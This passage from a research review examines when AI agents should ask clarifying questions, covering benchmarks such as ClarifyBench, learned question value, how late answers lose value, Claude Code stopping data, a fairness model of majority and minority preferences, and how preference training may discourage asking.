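| Which card? | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Which class and which card? | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The method then charges for repetition:

score = EVPI − λ × number of earlier questions about the same parameters

Suri and colleagues set λ to 0.5. The agent asks the question with the highest score, and acts once the highest score falls below a tenth of its certainty about the best tool call. The first question about any parameter carries no penalty, so combining both questions into one always scores best here, even if the user would find two short questions easier.

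If the agent asks about the class and the card separately, it starts with the class. The user might answer "economy" and then say "the usual one" for the card, which the agent can't identify. Asking about the card again has an EVPI of 0.5, which doesn't exceed the penalty of 0.5, so the agent picks a card and books. If the unclear answer had been about the class, with the card already settled, the EVPI of asking again would be 0.67 and the agent would ask. Whether the agent asks again depends on the number of options, even though charging the wrong card might be the worse mistake.

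Assuming that all options are equally likely can also put the questions in the wrong order. If the user flew economy on nine of the last ten trips and is equally likely to want either of two cards, guessing economy and one of the cards is right 45% of the time. Asking about the class raises this only to 50%, while asking about the card raises it to 90%.

Knowing the allowed values prevents some needless questions. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to call "Alex from work". The contact list has two people called Alex, but only one has a work number, so the agent doesn't need to ask which one. A partial answer also helps. If the user says "not business class", two of the three classes remain, and the certainty about that parameter rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

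Suri and colleagues argue that their method separates uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's own uncertainty. But a language model still decides which parameters to leave blank. If it fills in "economy" in every call it proposes, the agent will never ask which class the user wants.

### Fewer questions, but still too many on clear requests

To test the method, Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, a set of simulated conversations about editing documents, controlling a car, trading shares, booking travel and managing files. Some requests are clear, some leave out details and some are impossible as stated. A language model plays the user and often makes further requests, so a conversation needs about four tool calls on average. A call counts as correct only if its parameters are also right. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent's model.

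| Method | Correct calls, ambiguous requests | Questions | Correct calls, clear requests | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a tool for asking | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| The same, told to reason about ambiguity first | 54.3% | 2.07 | 67.0% | 2.14 |
| Kobalczyk and colleagues' information-gain method | 45.6% | 3.42 | 67.0% | 2.94 |
| Agent shown the allowed values in its prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
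| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

In the published version, Suri and colleagues (2026) report relative gains in coverage of 7–39% on ambiguous requests. The 39% gain is over the simplest agent. The 7% gain, a difference of four percentage points, is over an agent that saw the same lists of allowed values.

The reduction in questions is larger, but it doesn't come from telling clear requests from ambiguous ones. SAGE-Agent asked an average of 1.08 questions in conversations where the user had left nothing out, only 0.31 fewer than in ambiguous ones. The other methods asked more in both cases and were proportionally no more selective. Part of the reduction comes from the penalty for repetition. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cut questions by 18% on ambiguous requests and 27% on clear ones, while accuracy changed by less than 3%. All the compared agents asked some questions, so it's impossible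 to calculate how much each question added.

### Learning what an answer is worth

The number of values a parameter can take is a poor guide to how much the right one matters. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, had already tried to learn the value of an answer from past conversations. They used three technical help forums, where people often reply to a post by asking for a missing detail. In their example, someone needs help configuring environment variables on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. It is useful to ask which version of Ubuntu they have, but not what make their wifi card is. Asking whether they run one exact version on one kind of processor will probably get an uninformative "no".

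Rao and Daumé's formula, which they call EVPI, takes the usual average over possible answers. One neural network estimates how likely each answer is, and another estimates how useful the post would be with that answer added. The system takes its candidate questions from the ten most similar posts in the collection, and its candidate answers from the edits or replies that followed. Rao and Daumé collected 77,097 sets of a post, a question and an answer, and trained both networks on 61,678 of them. They counted the exchange that followed each post as useful and the nine borrowed from similar posts as useless, though they acknowledge that some of the borrowed questions were good. The formula doesn't subtract anything for the effort of answering, so it can be used to rank questions but not to decide whether any is worth asking.

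Ten experts in Unix administration then judged the candidate questions for 500 posts, with two experts for each post. The learned ranking matched their choices better than the simpler methods. But the experts' agreement on the single best question was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 on which questions were acceptable. About half the posts had more than three questions that both experts accepted, so avoiding a poor question probably matters more than finding the best one.

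### What bug reports leave out

Rao and Daumé had to guess how useful a question was from what people happened to ask. Software repair allows a more direct measure, because a program's tests show whether a fix works. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) used this measure to estimate which missing details most reduce the chance of a working fix.

The study sorted the missing information in 112 real bug reports, which experts had marked as unclear, into six kinds. GPT-5 then rewrote 500 reports to leave out chosen kinds of information. An agent based on an open model, Seed OSS 36B, tried to fix the bugs from 700 of these rewrites without asking any questions. It succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

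To divide the loss among the six kinds, the researchers trained a model to predict success from which kinds a report contained. They then calculated Shapley values, the averages that ShaQ uses to divide uncertainty among phrases. The table shows the resulting weights and how often two models, GPT-5 and CLARITI, asked about each kind. CLARITI is a small model that the researchers trained to ask better questions.

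| Missing information | Example | Weight | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | an error message | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to fix it | which function to change | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Versions and settings | the Python version | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| How to reproduce the bug | the command that triggers it | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | the correct output | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
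| Outside references | linked documentation | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

An error message may help most because it often includes the file and line where the program failed, which narrows the search. The order is only a rough guide, though, because the confidence intervals overlap. The weights also come from average absolute values, so they measure how strongly each kind of detail is associated with the outcome, not whether it helps.

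Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the details people leave out most often aren't the ones that matter most, but the paper is inconsistent about the two figures this depends on. Its table shows error information missing from 65% of the unclear reports and expected behaviour from 33%, while its text reverses the figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most commonly missing detail and the most important.

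### Questions that users can answer

A question about an important detail is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about the 500 shortened reports. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't.

The answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could copy or observe. Users can more easily share a stack trace (the list of steps a program was carrying out when it failed) than explain in what order the program's internal components run. They can more easily say which Python version they have than which would be best, and supply a ten-line script that shows the bug than describe a whole system. Requests to run a named command and paste the output also did better than questions about what would happen if someone restructured the code.

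The researchers trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, first on example questions and then with a reward. The reward depended equally on whether the report already answered the questions, whether they were generic or repetitive, whether the user could answer them, and how important the missing information was according to the weights above. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead rewards questions for reducing uncertainty.

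CLARITI asks all its questions before the repair agent starts work. In the test on 250 shortened reports, GPT-5 played the user and answered the questions from the full version of each report.

| Questions written by | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
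| CLARITI, trained on examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI, no reward for answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI, no reward for importance | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Nobody, but the agent saw the full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, but it asked far fewer questions. Compared with not asking, CLARITI fixed one more bug for every 21 questions, while GPT-5 fixed one more for every 39. The weights came from rewritten versions of the same 500 reports used for the test, which may have helped CLARITI a little.

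Dropping the reward for answerability removed almost all of the improvement. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions, but the other results make this doubtful. GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable, yet they raised success by seven percentage points. The version trained only on examples asked more answerable questions than the final model but hardly helped.

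Even for CLARITI, the simulated user could answer only about one question in three. The simulated user had only the information in the original report, so a real user might do better by running a command or taking a screenshot. But a real user may also have forgotten details or never have known them.

### The same answer, given later

Questions asked before the work starts can't cover problems that appear only during it. Gulati and colleagues measured how much less an answer helps when it arrives late. They used 84 tasks, each with a detail removed, from three collections: short jobs using online tools, work in a simulated company, and code repair. An agent attempted each task with the full instructions, without the missing detail, or with the detail supplied partway through in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

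The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. The agent couldn't ask questions, so the timing didn't depend on whether it noticed that a detail was missing. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did all three kinds of task, and DeepSeek V3.2 did only the first. The table shows how often a model completed a task in at least one of three attempts. "Goal" means what to produce, "input" means which data to use or where to find it, and "constraint" means a rule the result must follow.

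| Task and missing detail | Full instructions | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Online tools, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repair, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Code repair, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
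| Company work, goal | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Company work, input | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |

The benefit falls most sharply in the first row. An early message about the goal raised success by 38 percentage points, but the same message 30% of the way through the task raised it by only ten. In one of these tasks, the user wanted data suitable for a spreadsheet, and every model assumed JSON, a format for programs, instead of CSV. Halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions to switch to CSV. By 90% of the way through, all three had finished in the wrong format.

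Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to settle goals within the first tenth of a task but can wait until about halfway to ask about inputs. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records, for example, may find it by searching the database. But on the online tasks, the benefit of input information also fell early, from 13 points at 10% of the task to three at 30%, about the same proportional drop as for goals. In code repair, goal information kept more of its value than input information did. At 90% of the task, a message about the goal still added 25 points, compared with 40 for an early one, while a message about the input added 12, compared with 37. The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as the kind of information.

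The samples are also small. The first row covers 18 task-model pairs, so the drop between 10% and 30% is a fall from 14 successes to 9. There were too few tasks with missing background knowledge to judge its effect, and nobody could measure the effect of missing constraints in the online tasks, because the models succeeded only 12% of the time whether or not they had the constraints.

According to the paper's abstract, clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The results clearly support this only for input information supplied 90% of the way through an online task, where the success rate was 25%, compared with 33% without clarification. In code repair, even the clarifications given latest in the task, whether about goals, inputs or constraints, raised success by 12 to 25 percentage points over no clarification.

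To explain the decline, Gulati and colleagues set an upper limit on what a late answer can be worth:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail. If an answer would have been worth 40 points at the start and half the actions depended on the detail, the limit is 20 points. This assumes the agent can't undo those actions. A developer or an agent can usually rewrite code, which may be why late answers kept so much of their value in coding tasks. Some of the repairs also took only one action with full instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same point and timing couldn't matter.

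A late answer can waste work even when the task succeeds. In the simulated company, the share of earlier actions that an agent with full instructions wouldn't have taken rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through the task to 22% when it came at 90%. In code repair, the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits on the wasted work, since some of the extra actions were searches that taught the agent something useful.

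The experiment doesn't show when an agent should *ask*, because the messages took none of a user's time and were always relevant. An agent that immediately asks about the customer table takes up the user's time with something it might have found in two steps. Waiting helps less when the missing detail is the user's goal, because the agent can't look up in a database which format the user has in mind.

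### When models choose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in the simulated company in which models could ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, even though the prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it. Because of that prompt, these rates may be higher than the models' usual rates. Newer models have since replaced all three.

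The paper labels GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but every task had something missing, so it's hard to say that asking in half of them was too much. Asking late may not have done much harm either, because information about the goal made almost no difference at any point in these company tasks. The evidence for asking early comes from the online tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%, although Claude asked less often and later. Claude also asked broader questions, such as what format the user wanted, while GPT-5.2 asked narrower ones, such as whether to use the first quarter of the financial or calendar year. The two models differ in too many other ways for this to show which style of question works better.

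### Coding agents in use

Anthropic's data on Claude Code come from real work, where some requests are clear and the user can step in at any time. Claude stops to ask more often than users interrupt it, and the gap widens as tasks get harder. On the most complex goals, Claude asks questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupt in 7.1%, according to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic.

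Many of these stops have little to do with an ambiguous request. Anthropic had Claude categorize the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic information | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% |
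| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The first and third reasons concern what the user wants, and together they make up about half of the stops. A password is closer to one of Suri and colleagues' missing parameters, except that the agent can't guess it. Approval differs from both because the agent may know exactly what the user wants and still need permission.

Apart from supplying missing context or corrections, the most common reason users interrupted Claude was that it was slow, had stalled or was doing too much (17% of interruptions). Users interrupted to change the requirements in only 5% of cases. Some of the corrections might have been unnecessary if Claude had asked first, but the study didn't measure how many. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how often it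 asks.

New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it 750 times do so in more than 40%. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who spots a wrong assumption at the end of a turn usually loses little time. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. In a turn that long, an agent that misreads the goal early could spend most of an hour on the wrong task before the user sees the result.

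## Who loses when the assistant guesses: a model of majority and minority tastes

An assistant that meets a new user knows only what people in general tend to want. In the flight example, an assistant that was 95% sure of Oregon did best to book without asking. If that figure is the share of users who mean Oregon, the assistant will send the other 5% to the wrong city. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) presents a small mathematical model of who gains and who loses from such guesses.

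### Two kinds of traveller

In the model, a user wants something with n features, each of which can take one of two values. One of the paper's examples is a holiday, where some travellers generally want cheap activities and others want expensive ones. The two groups start with opposite preferences on every feature. Each feature then flips with probability p, because someone on a tight budget may still splurge on one dinner. The assistant knows p and the size of each group, but not which group the user belongs to. It asks about k features and guesses the rest. The user's utility is

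U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. The assistant always gets a feature right if it asks about it, but the question costs as much as a right feature is worth, so the two cancel out. U is therefore the number of right guesses among the features the assistant didn't ask about. A question pays only if the answer improves those guesses by more than the loss of one feature to guess.

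With ten features, two equal groups and p = 0.1, each guess made without a question has a 50% chance of being right, so the expected utility is 5. If the assistant asks about one feature, it can guess that the other nine follow the same pattern. Each guess is right if the guessed feature and the one it asked about are both typical of the user's group or both flipped, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The expected utility is then 9 × 0.82 = 7.38, so the question is well worth asking.

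Another question would not be worth asking. If its answer agrees with the earlier one, the assistant's guesses stay the same, and if it disagrees, the assistant is back to a coin toss. The average accuracy is still 0.82 but now applies to only eight features, so the utility falls to 6.56.

With p = 0.4, people's tastes only weakly follow their group, so one answer reveals little about the others. Each remaining guess is right with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and asking one question yields 4.68, less than the 5 from guessing immediately. One question breaks even at p = 1/3.

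### A majority of nine in ten

Suppose that 90% of users belong to one group, with p still at 0.1. An assistant that asks nothing gives everyone what the majority likes. On average, it gets nine out of ten features right for majority users and one out of ten for minority users, for an overall average of 8.2.

| Policy | Majority users | Minority users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 9.00 | 1.00 | 8.20 |
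| Ask about one feature and follow the answer | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| Ask about one feature and ignore the answer | 8.10 | 0.90 | 7.38 |
| Ask one question that reveals the group | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

One question raises the minority's score by 6.38 and lowers the majority's by 1.62, but majority users outnumber minority users nine to one, so the average falls by 0.82. Asking more questions doesn't help either. Even an assistant that knew the user's group after one question would average at most 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 on the nine remaining features, compared with 8.2 from guessing. With ten features and a 90% majority, asking never raises the average, whatever the value of p, because guessing yields 9 − 8p and asking yields at most 9 − 9p. With p = 0.1, the minority has to make up about 20% of users before one question raises the average.

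In the model, the assistant can't ask directly which group a user belongs to, because users may not know or may not want to say. The last row of the table shows that such a question wouldn't change the decision anyway. If the assistant asked it, each majority user would lose one point and each minority user would gain seven, but the average would still fall by 0.2.

The two middle rows have the same average but treat the minority very differently. When a user gives an answer typical of the minority, the assistant should consider both groups equally likely, because one in ten majority users would give the same answer. Following the answer and ignoring it are then equally good on average. If the majority were any larger, ignoring the answer would be better on average.

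Majority users would lose even if answering the question took no effort. They would get 8.38 features right instead of 9, because one in ten of them would give an unusual answer and be mistaken for a minority user. An effortless answer can make one group worse off even though it can't lower the average across all users when the assistant's beliefs are correct.

Chatbots make similar guesses about which country a user lives in. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short requests, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models described US rules in 74.5% of replies to English requests and China's rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese ones. A Chinese speaker living in Germany could easily get a fluent answer about the wrong country.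 Without that instruction, the models hedged between possible users more often, by comparing countries or keeping to general principles. Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the user's location or stating which country the answer covers.

### Giving more weight to those who do badly

Economists often measure welfare with a formula in which a gain counts for more if it goes to someone who has little. Park and colleagues use

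W = (1 / (1 − γ)) · average of U^(1 − γ)

where γ sets the aversion to inequality. At γ = 0, W is the ordinary average. As γ approaches 1, maximising W becomes equivalent to maximising the product of everyone's utilities, and as γ grows without limit, only the worst-off count.

The next table applies this to the two groups' average scores. To make the results comparable, it shows the score that would produce the same W if everyone received it.

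| γ | No question (9 and 1) | One question, answer followed (7.38 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.20 | 7.38 |
| 0.5 | 7.84 | 7.38 |
| 1 | 7.22 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 7.38 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 7.38 |

Asking becomes better at a γ of about 0.9. The assistant could also hedge without asking, for example by choosing eight features to suit the majority and two for the minority. That gives the groups 7.4 and 2.6, which is equivalent to 6.25 at γ = 2, so asking one question is still better.

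Park and colleagues apply the formula to each user's actual outcome rather than to group averages, so bad luck within a group counts too. The best number of questions then rises and later falls as γ increases. With 25 features, equal groups and p = 0.1, it is one at γ = 0, four at γ = 2, six at γ = 5 and two at γ = 10, and it eventually drops to zero.

It rises at first because extra answers prevent the worst mistakes. After one question, the assistant assigns 10% of users to the wrong group and gets most of their features wrong. That share falls to 2.8% after three questions.

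The later fall happens because questions use up utility. Ten features with two values each allow 1,024 possible sets of tastes. If the assistant asks nothing, only one set scores zero, the exact opposite of the assistant's guess. After one question, two sets score zero, one for each possible answer, and every further question doubles the number. If the assistant asks about every feature, every user scores zero, because the questions use up all the utility the features provide.

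When γ is very high, only avoiding zero scores matters, so the assistant asks nothing and chooses five features to suit each group. With equal groups and p = 0.1, only about six users in a million then get nothing right. But both groups score 5 on average, and asking one question would raise each group's average to 7.38. The assistant doesn't ask because about 4% of users would then score zero. A designer who mainly wants to protect minority users would probably choose a much lower γ.

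Stronger aversion to inequality doesn't steadily make the assistant's output more varied either. In the example with 25 features, the entropy of the output rises from 1.23 bits at γ = 2 to 2.42 at γ = 5, then falls to 1.50 at γ = 10. The entropy rises and falls with the number of questions the assistant asks, because an assistant that learns little about its users can't give them very different outputs.

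### Ten kinds of sushi

Park and colleagues tested the model on real preferences from a survey by Toshihiro Kamishima, described in PrefLib's *Sushi Data (00014)* (2014), in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The researchers counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. A program asked about k kinds, in an order based on information gain, and guessed the most likely answer for the rest. The penalty for each question was 0.3 of the value of a right answer instead of the full value.

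Average welfare didn't rise above its starting level until the program asked three questions. It was highest at four and then declined. At γ = 5 the best number was nine, and at γ = 10 it was all ten. Welfare didn't later fall as it does in the theory, because each question reduces utility by less here, and someone who answers every question still has a utility of 10 − 3 = 7.

The result for strong aversion to inequality is doubtful, however. Everyone in this test likes exactly two kinds, so an assistant that guessed "not liked" for all ten would be wrong twice for every user. Everyone would score 8 without answering any questions, so scores would be equal and higher than 7. The tenth question is also unnecessary, because the first nine answers determine the last. The preference for asking about everything must therefore come partly from how the program filled in its guesses, so the test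 is weak evidence that real tastes call for so many questions.

### If the assistant misjudges its users

The model assumes that the assistant knows exactly how common each taste is. A wrong estimate can keep it from asking, as with the overconfident flight assistant. If it puts the majority at 90% when the true figure is 60%, users will average 5.8 instead of 7.38. Not asking also keeps the assistant from discovering its mistake.

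Language models may be poor at estimating how common different views are. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models answered survey questions on eight issues in the roles of 640 people. Their answers differed from the real population's by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Each model got the direction of the differences between demographic groups right in at most 51 of 110 comparisons. An assistant that relies on its own impression of the population could make similar errors about tastes in holidays or emails, though these aren't the same as opinions on public issues.

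*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models users who decide how much to tell an AI. If the AI underestimates how common unusual tastes are, people with those tastes bear almost all of the resulting loss. People with common tastes accept the default output either way. When everyone uses the AI, slightly overestimating how common unusual tastes are can raise average utility.

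An assistant can instead learn the pattern of preferences from data. Bose, Li and colleagues did this in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), using complete profiles of simulated users that covered matters such as tone and level of detail. On a scale where a generic answer scores 0% and one based on the user's full profile scores 100%, answers suited to the average user scored 72% to 82%. Five well-chosen questions raised this to between 77% and 87%, about one point per question. An assistant that considers only the average might not ask, even though an average gain of one point could mean a large gain for a few people and none for the rest.

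The model also assumes that a question burdens every user equally. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes gathering more information about some groups or individuals than others to even out a classifier's errors. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) objects that this can mean collecting more data on people whom institutions already watch more closely, and that a question about gender identity burdens trans people more than others. Wang and Suresh similarly warn that frequent questions may burden newcomers who don't yet know a country's official terms. In the ten-feature example, minority users would still gain from one question unless its burden on them outweighed the benefit of 7.38 more right features, so a somewhat heavier burden wouldn't reverse the result.

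Real users also don't divide neatly into two opposed groups. Someone may share the majority's taste in hotels but a small minority's taste in food, so their answer about hotels would mislead the assistant about food. The model also leaves out corrections, which would let minority users fix a bad guess, though they would have to make far more of them than other users.

### Rules that use the average benefit

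For a new user, an assistant's belief about the intent is essentially a list of how common each intent is. The value of information (VoI) averages over possible intents, so it also averages over different people. A VoI too low to justify a question may mean that asking would help everyone a little, or that it would help a few people a great deal. Entropy thresholds have the same weakness, because entropy is low whenever a large majority shares one intent.

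Looking only one question ahead makes this worse, because the assistant may not ask even when asking would raise average utility. Suppose the majority is again 90%, but each question lowers utility by 0.3. One answer raises the average number of right features from 8.2 to 8.38, a VoI of 0.18, so an assistant that compares only this gain with the 0.3 won't ask. If it instead asked once, and asked again only when the answer was unusual for the majority, it would need 1.18 questions per user on average, and average utility would rise from 8.2 to 8.58. Majority users would drop from 9 to 8.72 and minority users would rise from 1 to 7.32, so only the minority loses when the assistant doesn't ask.

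Changing what the rule averages addresses the problem more directly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a related decision, namely whose preferences to collect when there is money for only some human labels in a training set. They prove that maximising average label quality can leave one group's needs unmet even when the budget could have met everyone's. Their method ranks each possible label roughly by

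expected improvement × the person's weight × (current utility)^(−γ)

leaving out a small constant and writing their inequality setting in terms of γ. At γ = 1, a small improvement for someone with a utility of 1 counts nine times as much as the same improvement for someone with a utility of 9.

An assistant can decide whether to ask without identifying which of these people it is talking to, by applying the welfare formula to the utility under each possible intent and then averaging the results. In the ten-feature example, this changes the decision from guessing to asking at γ = 1. The designer still has to choose γ, and so decide how much the majority should give up for the minority to get what it wants.

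## Preference labels that discourage asking, and how to change them

Few assistants in everyday use calculate a value of information or a welfare formula before replying. Whether they ask depends mostly on habits learned in training. In one stage of that training, an annotator reads a conversation and marks the better of two possible next messages from the assistant. Developers then adjust the model to produce more of what annotators chose, a process known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

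### A finished guess against an unfinished conversation

Suppose an annotator compares two replies to the request for a Friday flight to Portland. One says the assistant has booked a flight to Portland, Oregon, and the other asks "Oregon or Maine?" If the annotator credits each reply only with what it has achieved so far, the guess is worth 0.7 on average. The question is worth −0.1, because it has booked nothing and has taken up the user's time. One turn later, it would have led to the right booking and would be worth 0.9, but the annotator never sees that turn.

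Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why models so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request. An annotator could try to imagine the rest of the conversation, but would have to guess what the user would say and whether the model would use the reply well.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, write the same argument as a mismatch between two goals:

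training goal: the highest average of U(θ, request, one reply)

user's goal: the highest average of U(θ, whole conversation)

The first average also covers the intents that annotators imagine, while the second covers those of real users. If every annotator happens to think of Oregon, the guess appears to score even higher than 0.7.

A mild preference among annotators can have a large effect on the model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common training method, fits the model so that

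P(annotator prefers the guess) = σ(β · [log(π(guess)/π₀(guess)) − log(π(question)/π₀(question))])

Here π is the probability that the model gives a reply, π₀ is the same probability before this stage of training, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The setting β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If annotators prefer the guess a fraction w of the time, the exact solution is

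π(guess)/π(question) = π₀(guess)/π₀(question) × (w/(1 − w))^(1/β)

Suppose that a model guesses and asks equally often at first, with β at 0.1. If 60% of annotators prefer the guess, the ratio of guesses to questions becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model asks less than 2% of the time. If 60% prefer the question instead, it asks 98% of the time. Training usually stops well short of the exact solution, but labels that slightly favor the wrong choice could produce a model that hardly ever asks, or one that asks about nearly everything.

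### Does this training lower the clarification rate?

Neither study tested that directly. Zhang and colleagues say they "speculate" about the cause, and Herlihy and colleagues call it a conjecture.

Herlihy and colleagues did show that the behaviour exists. They took 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model classify them. More than 23% lacked something important. One request for parking near 72nd Street, for example, didn't name the city. GPT-4 then answered these requests, along with invented ones for films, gifts and plants. It replied directly far more often than it did anything else, however much the request left out. When it didn't reply directly, it most often hedged with a long reply covering several possibilities rather than asking a short question.

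GPT-4 was trained with RLHF, but also on huge amounts of text and on example conversations in which an answer usually comes right after a request. Any of these could have taught it to answer straight away. To isolate the effect of the preference labels, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same pairs of guesses and questions, one with labels based on the reply alone and the other with labels based on the outcome, and compare how often each copy asks.

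Zhang and colleagues came close to running this experiment. They trained models with labels based on the outcome, and the models asked more. They also used a reward model (a program that predicts people's preferences) trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. But this model only ranked clarifying questions against each other, so its results don't show whether single-turn labels favour guesses over questions.

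Preference training might also discourage questions indirectly. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that it damages a model's calibration and encourages overconfident wording. An assistant that wrongly assigns Oregon a probability of 0.95 has little reason to ask, even if nobody marked down questions during training.

### Labelling a question by where it leads

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues let the conversation run for one more exchange before anyone judges it. They call the result a *double-turn* preference, and producing it takes five steps.

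1. The model produces six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each question, a simulated user with a known intent gives a reply. The procedure repeats this for every intent on record.
3. The model reads each reply and gives a final answer.
4. Each question scores the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users it satisfies as it stands.
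5. The candidate with the higher score wins each comparison. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

DPO then trains the model on the winners and losers.

Suppose three people ask who won the 2023 World Cup. Two mean the women's football tournament, which Spain won, and one means the rugby tournament, which South Africa won.

| Candidate | What happens | Users satisfied | Label against the guess |
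|---|---|---|---|
| "Spain" | No further exchange | 2 of 3 | – |
| "Which sport do you mean?" | The model knows both winners | 3 of 3 | question wins |
| "Which sport do you mean?" | The model gets the rugby winner wrong | 2 of 3 | tie, so the guess wins |
| "Do you mean the final?" | The reply doesn't reveal the sport | at most 2 of 3 | guess wins |

The third row shows an advantage over labels that only mark a request as ambiguous. The request is as ambiguous as in the second row, but this model can't usefully act on the reply, so it learns not to ask. A stronger model would get the opposite label for the same question.

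The tie rule works like a very small penalty for asking. A question wins if it satisfies even one more user, however much effort it takes to answer. With three users, the smallest possible gain is one third, so subtracting the 0.1 used in the flight example would change none of these labels. With 20 users, one extra satisfied user is a gain of only 0.05, so the question would still win under the tie rule but would lose to the guess with a penalty of 0.1.

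In the experiments, each distinct recorded answer stood for one simulated user. The two football fans would therefore count as one user, and guessing "Spain" would satisfy one user of two. A question that satisfied only the rugby fan would tie with that guess instead of scoring below it. Counting this way protects people with unusual intents, who would be outvoted if the majority of annotators decided. It also makes asking look more valuable than it would be for the average user, because common and rare readings count equally.

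### Better answers, from models that always asked

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three small models that are now well out of date, using 1,960 questions from AmbigQA. GPT-4 simulated the user. The F1 score in the table, which runs from 0 to 100, combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of wanted answers it gave.

| Training | Share of requests on which it asked | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
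|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitate example questions | 100% | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then rank questions by single-turn preferences | 100% | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then rank questions by final answers | 100% | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Imitate both questions and answers | 12%, 40%, 43% | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| The same, then double-turn labels with the tie rule | 56%, 57%, 61% | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

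The paper's headline gain of about 5% is the difference between the third and fourth rows, which ranges from 4.4 to 5.6 points. The models in both rows ask every time, so the gain comes from asking better questions, not from knowing when to ask.

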